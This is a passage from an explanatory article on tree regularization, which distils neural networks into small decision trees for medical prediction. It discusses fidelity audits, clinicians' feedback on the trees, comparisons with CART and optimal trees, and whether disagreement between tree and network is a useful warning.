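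Tree regularization can produce such a tree even when the developer is honest. In the loan example, the tree would need at least one more test, on group membership, for everyone whose income is above the threshold in order to show the unfair rejections. That test would raise the APL, and with a minimum leaf size above 100, CART couldn't separate the minority applicants. The penalty may lead training to remove the discrimination from the network, which would be a benefit, or the discrimination may remain without appearing in the tree. The developer also chooses λ, the minimum leaf size and the random seed, so a dishonest developer could try many settings and publish the most presentable tree.

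An auditor with access to the network can guard against this simply by calculating fidelity separately for each group. In the example, fidelity is 100% for the 900 majority applicants and 70% for the 100 minority applicants. In all 30 disagreements, the network rejects an applicant the tree would accept.

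## What is the tree good for, and why keep the network?

A distilled tree that sometimes disagrees with its network can still be useful if it helps a doctor notice mistakes or make better decisions. Wu and colleagues showed their trees to a few specialists to look for signs of this. They also compared the trees with ordinary decision trees, which is relevant to whether a hospital that has the tree still needs the network.

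### What the specialists said

For *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu and colleagues consulted one expert on treating sepsis. He said the trees helped him understand what the network might be doing and decide whether to trust it. He found the ventilation tree sensible because it tests the oxygen in the patient's air supply, the breathing rate, and the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood, which all measure how well someone is breathing. But the printed tree tests the coma score first, and that test alone determines the prediction for 67% of the hours, so the breathing measurements affect only the rest.

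The tree that predicts death in hospital seemed counter-intuitive to the same expert. It predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it. Wu and colleagues say this led to hypotheses about how variables missing from the data had affected training.

A simpler explanation may be that this tree's "on" and "off" labels are swapped, as they probably are in other printed sepsis trees. As printed, the tree predicts death for patients aged 64 or under with low blood urea (a sign of healthy kidneys) and enough platelets, and survival for older patients with high urea. A network that made such predictions would probably have an AUC well below 0.5, but this one's AUC is 0.72. If we swap the labels, all 13 tests affect the predicted risk as a doctor would expect. For example, a faster heart rate and slower blood clotting raise it.

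The swap doesn't explain everything, because the network would then predict death for 65% of the hours, which seems far too many. But if the swap did happen, the expert was looking for medical reasons for a labelling mistake. He still noticed that something was wrong, which nobody could have done by reading the network's 41,400 weights.

For the regional version, Wu and colleagues showed nine sepsis trees to an intensive-care specialist. He found the regions helpful because they matched the categories of patients he already had in mind, including those unlikely to need treatment. He confirmed that the coma score should be a key factor for ventilation. He also thought the vasopressor trees reflected when doctors would use these drugs and when they would choose another treatment, such as fluids for a patient producing little urine.

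He also asked for the oxygen test to be higher up in the ventilation tree so that he could see its effect more clearly. A tree with that test first could give the same answers, though its paths might be longer. He noticed that the sedation and ventilation trees were similar, and suggested defining the regions by ventilation status as well as SOFA score.

The similarity he noticed may indicate a flaw in the model. Doctors often sedate patients on a ventilator, and sedation lowers the coma score. The network could therefore be using a low score to recognize patients already on a ventilator rather than those who need one. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the specialist had this in mind, but a short tree makes this kind of problem easy to see.

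A physician who treats HIV examined the regional trees for predicting death and confirmed the link between viral load and mortality. He noted that the trees for patients with weaker immune systems include more drugs, which makes sense because these patients need more aggressive treatment. In the printed trees, the one labeled "low mortality" tests for three drugs and the one labeled "high mortality" tests for only one, so they match his observation only if "high" and "low" refer to immunity.

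In the regional paper, Wu and colleagues also showed an HIV clinician two trees for the same high-risk region, one distilled and the other an ordinary decision tree trained on data from that region. He preferred the distilled tree because its tests captured more genetic information about the virus, which he could use to reason about drug resistance. This is the only case in the three papers where a person compared a distilled tree with an ordinary one, and it involved one person and one pair of trees.

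These were consultations, not controlled studies. Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether having a tree helped doctors predict the network's answers, catch more of its errors or make better decisions. A controlled study could give three groups of doctors the same predictions from the network, with some errors planted among them. One group would also get the distilled tree, another would get an ordinary tree, and the third would get nothing else. The researchers could then count how many of the planted errors each group corrected.

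### Why not use the tree alone?

If the tree predicts well enough, a hospital can use it alone. Doctors can then trace exactly how it makes each prediction, and there is no second model whose predictions might differ. Otherwise, the hospital has a reason to keep the network, but doctors can't use the tree to understand the cases where the network predicts better.

For yes-or-no answers, this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the tree and the network disagree on a share d of patients, and the network is right in a share r of those disagreements. Then

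network's accuracy − tree's accuracy = d × (2r − 1)

Any difference in accuracy between the network and the tree comes from patients on whom they disagree, because when they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 10% of patients and the network is right about 70% of those, the network is 4 percentage points more accurate than the tree.

A network that agrees with its tree on every yes-or-no answer can still have a slightly higher AUC, because it can rank the patients within a leaf better. But the tree doesn't explain that ranking either.

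In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against explaining black boxes. She argued that high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice, should rely on models people can understand directly. An explanation is wrong about some cases unless it matches the black box perfectly, and then the black box is unnecessary. Keeping both also means having two models to check. If a patient gets a bad prediction, someone has to work out whether the fault lies in the network, the tree or the mismatch between them.

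Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and lab results. Tree regularization depends on the same kind of data. If Rudin is right, people need the method least on the data where it works best, because an interpretable model may be as accurate as the network there.

### Ordinary trees and regularized networks

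Wu and colleagues disagree with her about accuracy, at least on their own data. They say that standalone decision trees, which CART grows from the true labels, are noticeably less accurate than their regularized networks. The appendix to *Beyond Sparsity* lists one standalone tree for each dataset. Here is how these trees compare with some of the penalized networks:

| Outcome | AUC of the standalone tree | Its APL | AUC of the network | APL of the distilled tree |
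|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (λ = 500) | 0.867 | 59.2 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Sepsis, ventilation (λ = 2,000) | 0.851 | 76.2 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| Sepsis, death in hospital (λ = 2,000) | 0.702 | 76.2 | 0.723 | 48.2 |
| HIV, death (λ = 300) | 0.760 | 62.2 | 0.818 | 54.1 |
| HIV, low CD4 count (λ = 300) | 0.594 | 62.2 | 0.726 | 54.1 |

The sepsis and HIV path lengths are sums over several outcomes. On speech, the network has a higher AUC than the standalone tree, with less than half the path length. The standalone tree does better on ventilation. With a milder penalty (λ = 70), however, the network's AUC is higher on all five sepsis outcomes, by 0.03 to 0.06, and its trees are still shorter.

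However, in the last two columns, the AUC is for the network and the path length is for the tree. The appendix doesn't list an AUC for the distilled tree's predictions, which are what someone following the tree would get. On speech, where the tree and the network disagree on about 15% of test cases, the tree's AUC could be well below 0.900.

The networks also use data from earlier time steps, while the standalone trees use only data from the current one. A standalone tree could use some of this history if researchers added features such as the change in blood pressure over the last six hours.

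The journal paper has a fairer comparison, between distilled trees and ordinary CART trees. Wu and colleagues plotted the AUCs of both, along with those of the networks, for vasopressor treatment in the sepsis data. At similar path lengths, the distilled trees had higher AUCs than the CART trees, especially in the middle of the range. They performed much like the network when the penalty was strong, but copied it less closely when the penalty was weak.

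This result is important because it concerns the model a doctor would read. If it holds up, a hospital could train the network and then keep only the tree. But the plot covers one outcome in one dataset, and Wu and colleagues don't quantify or explain the difference.

### How a network can improve a tree

A tree can learn more from a network's predictions than from what happened to the patients. One likely reason is that outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose five similar patients each have a 30% risk of dying. The best yes-or-no prediction for all of them is "no". But there is a 16% chance that at least three of them die, and a leaf that held only these five would then predict "yes". A network trained on thousands of patients might give each of them a risk of about 30%. It would predict "no" for all five, and so would a tree fitted to its predictions.

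Chance also makes ordinary trees longer. In a group of 100 patients with a 20% risk of death, about 20 die, and CART searches for tests that separate them from the other 80. If the network predicts "no" for all 100, the group is already pure, so CART stops.

The penalty may also help. CART grows a tree greedily, choosing each test for its immediate benefit. Tree regularization favors networks whose answers CART can reproduce with few tests despite this greediness, so training in effect adjusts the labels to suit CART.

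Researchers could also test how much the penalty contributes by distilling trees from an unpenalized network and from a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many trees. If those trees did just as well, the benefit would come from cleaner labels and wouldn't require tree regularization. The TREPAN results from 1996 suggest that cleaner labels explain at least part of the benefit. TREPAN's trees beat ordinary C4.5 trees even though the networks weren't trained to be simple, but TREPAN also had the advantage of generating extra inputs.

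### Better trees than CART

All of Wu and colleagues' comparisons use CART trees, which may not show how well a small tree can do. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* points out that CART doesn't optimize any overall objective, so an accurate small tree may exist even if CART can't find it. The essay criticizes Breiman, one of CART's inventors, for judging decision trees in general by how well CART trees predict.

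An optimal tree algorithm looks for the tree of a given size that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but recent algorithms can handle hundreds of thousands of examples if the trees are small. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) found that on 109 real datasets, optimal trees are on average both smaller and more accurate than greedy ones. Earlier researchers had put the accuracy gain over CART at 1 to 2 percentage points. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that this claim makes sense only when both trees have the same depth limit. Without a limit, greedy trees can be just as accurate, but they are larger, and more data doesn't close the size gap.

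Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*. Their algorithm chooses the first test by counting the errors the whole tree below it would make, whereas CART checks only how well the test immediately separates the groups. The moving-horizon algorithm can skip many thresholds because moving a threshold past m examples changes the lowest possible number of errors by at most m. If the best tree so far makes 100 errors and a new threshold leads to 120, no threshold within 20 examples of the new one can lead to fewer than 100.

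This method finds the best possible tree when no path has more than two tests, so it would solve the earlier example in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is on. For deeper trees, it saves time by using CART to estimate the lower parts. On eight datasets with more than 10,000 examples, its average test accuracy was 3.66% higher than CART's.

Using CART for the lower parts of the tree is a reasonable shortcut. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) examined many near-optimal trees and found that their tests match the greedy choice more often closer to the leaves. CART's serious mistakes are therefore more likely to be near the top.

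The size of the advantage depends on how researchers limit the trees. In *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025), the optimal trees were more accurate than CART trees of the same depth, but they were also larger because they usually used nearly every leaf the limit allowed. When the researchers instead limited the number of leaves and allowed CART one extra, CART did better than the optimal trees.

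CART may compare best on average path length (APL). Van der Linden and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Murthy and Salzberg on artificial data, in which the deepest path in a greedy tree was on average about twice as long as in the true tree, but the APL was very close to optimal. Comparing trees by APL could therefore make CART look better than comparing them by depth.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* notes that optimal trees are optimal only for the training data and may not be the best trees for new patients. However, *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) proves that, for certain classes of problems, as the amount of data grows, the errors of these trees on new data shrink as fast as any method can guarantee.

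So the CART baseline is probably too weak, perhaps by a few percentage points of accuracy when the trees must be shallow. We can't convert that into a difference in AUC, but it could shrink or remove the distilled trees' advantage in the 2021 plot. The same algorithms could improve the distilled trees, because they can fit a network's predictions as easily as true outcomes. These algorithms would be too slow to compute the APL of hundreds of networks during training, but the hospital needs only one final tree for each outcome.

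A fair experiment would train a greedy tree and an optimal tree on the true outcomes, and another of each on the network's answers, with all four the same size. If the optimal tree trained on the true outcomes did as well as the best distilled tree, the hospital wouldn't need the network even to train a tree.

### The case for keeping the network

Wu and colleagues ask whether a deep network can be simulatable, "or at least frequently human-simulable". They want a network that follows simple rules for most patients but can use more complicated ones for difficult cases, and they don't claim that the tree can fully replace it. In the regional paper, they let users decide how closely the tree must agree with the network.

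Doctors can work through the tree when it agrees with the network, and Wu and colleagues recommend more precaution when the two disagree. If the network's extra accuracy saves lives at a hospital, giving it up for a complete explanation would mean more deaths.

The argument for keeping the network is strongest where small trees predict badly, as they did in the image experiments. Networks also fit more easily into larger systems. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* notes that optimal trees are hard to combine with models that learn from several kinds of data, such as images and text, because those models usually rely on gradient descent.

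In medicine, though, doctors often most want an explanation in the difficult cases. For those patients, the hospital gets a prediction from the network without an explanation, and a warning that the tree disagrees, so it matters a lot how useful the warning is.

### Is disagreement a useful warning?

Wu and colleagues report how often the tree and the network disagree, but not how often the network is wrong when they do. Their papers therefore don't test the warning. The 1996 TREPAN results allow a rough test, because they include the accuracy of both models and their fidelity. With yes-or-no answers, these three numbers are enough to work out how often the network was wrong in each situation:

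| Data set | Network wrong when the tree agrees | Network wrong when the tree disagrees | Share of the network's errors with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15% | 27% | 10% |
| DNA promoters | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 4% | 32% | 42% |
| Congressional votes | 7% | 33% | 17% |

The network was about two to nine times as likely to be wrong when the tree disagreed with it as when the tree agreed. Even when they disagreed, the network was right more often than the tree, so a doctor who always switched to the tree's answer would make more mistakes. The sensible response to a disagreement would be to look at the patient more closely.

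The warning also missed many errors. On the heart disease data, it missed nine out of ten of the network's mistakes because the tree made the same ones. Tree regularization could make this worse because it pushes the network towards answers that a small tree can copy. The two models may then share more of their errors than the networks and trees did in 1996, when the networks weren't trained to resemble trees.

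Frequent warnings are a problem too. In the sepsis data, the tree and the network disagree on 19% of test cases about whether the patient will die in hospital. If a hospital ran both models every hour and issued a warning whenever they disagreed, doctors would get four or five warnings per patient per day for this outcome alone, and might soon start to ignore them.

A hospital could also use a simpler warning that doesn't need a tree, by flagging the patients whose predicted probabilities are nearest to 50%. The tree and the network probably disagree about many of the same patients, because a small tree only roughly follows the network's border between "yes" and "no". To compare the two warnings, researchers could flag equal numbers of patients with each and count how many of the network's errors each one catches. They could do this with existing test data, without involving doctors.
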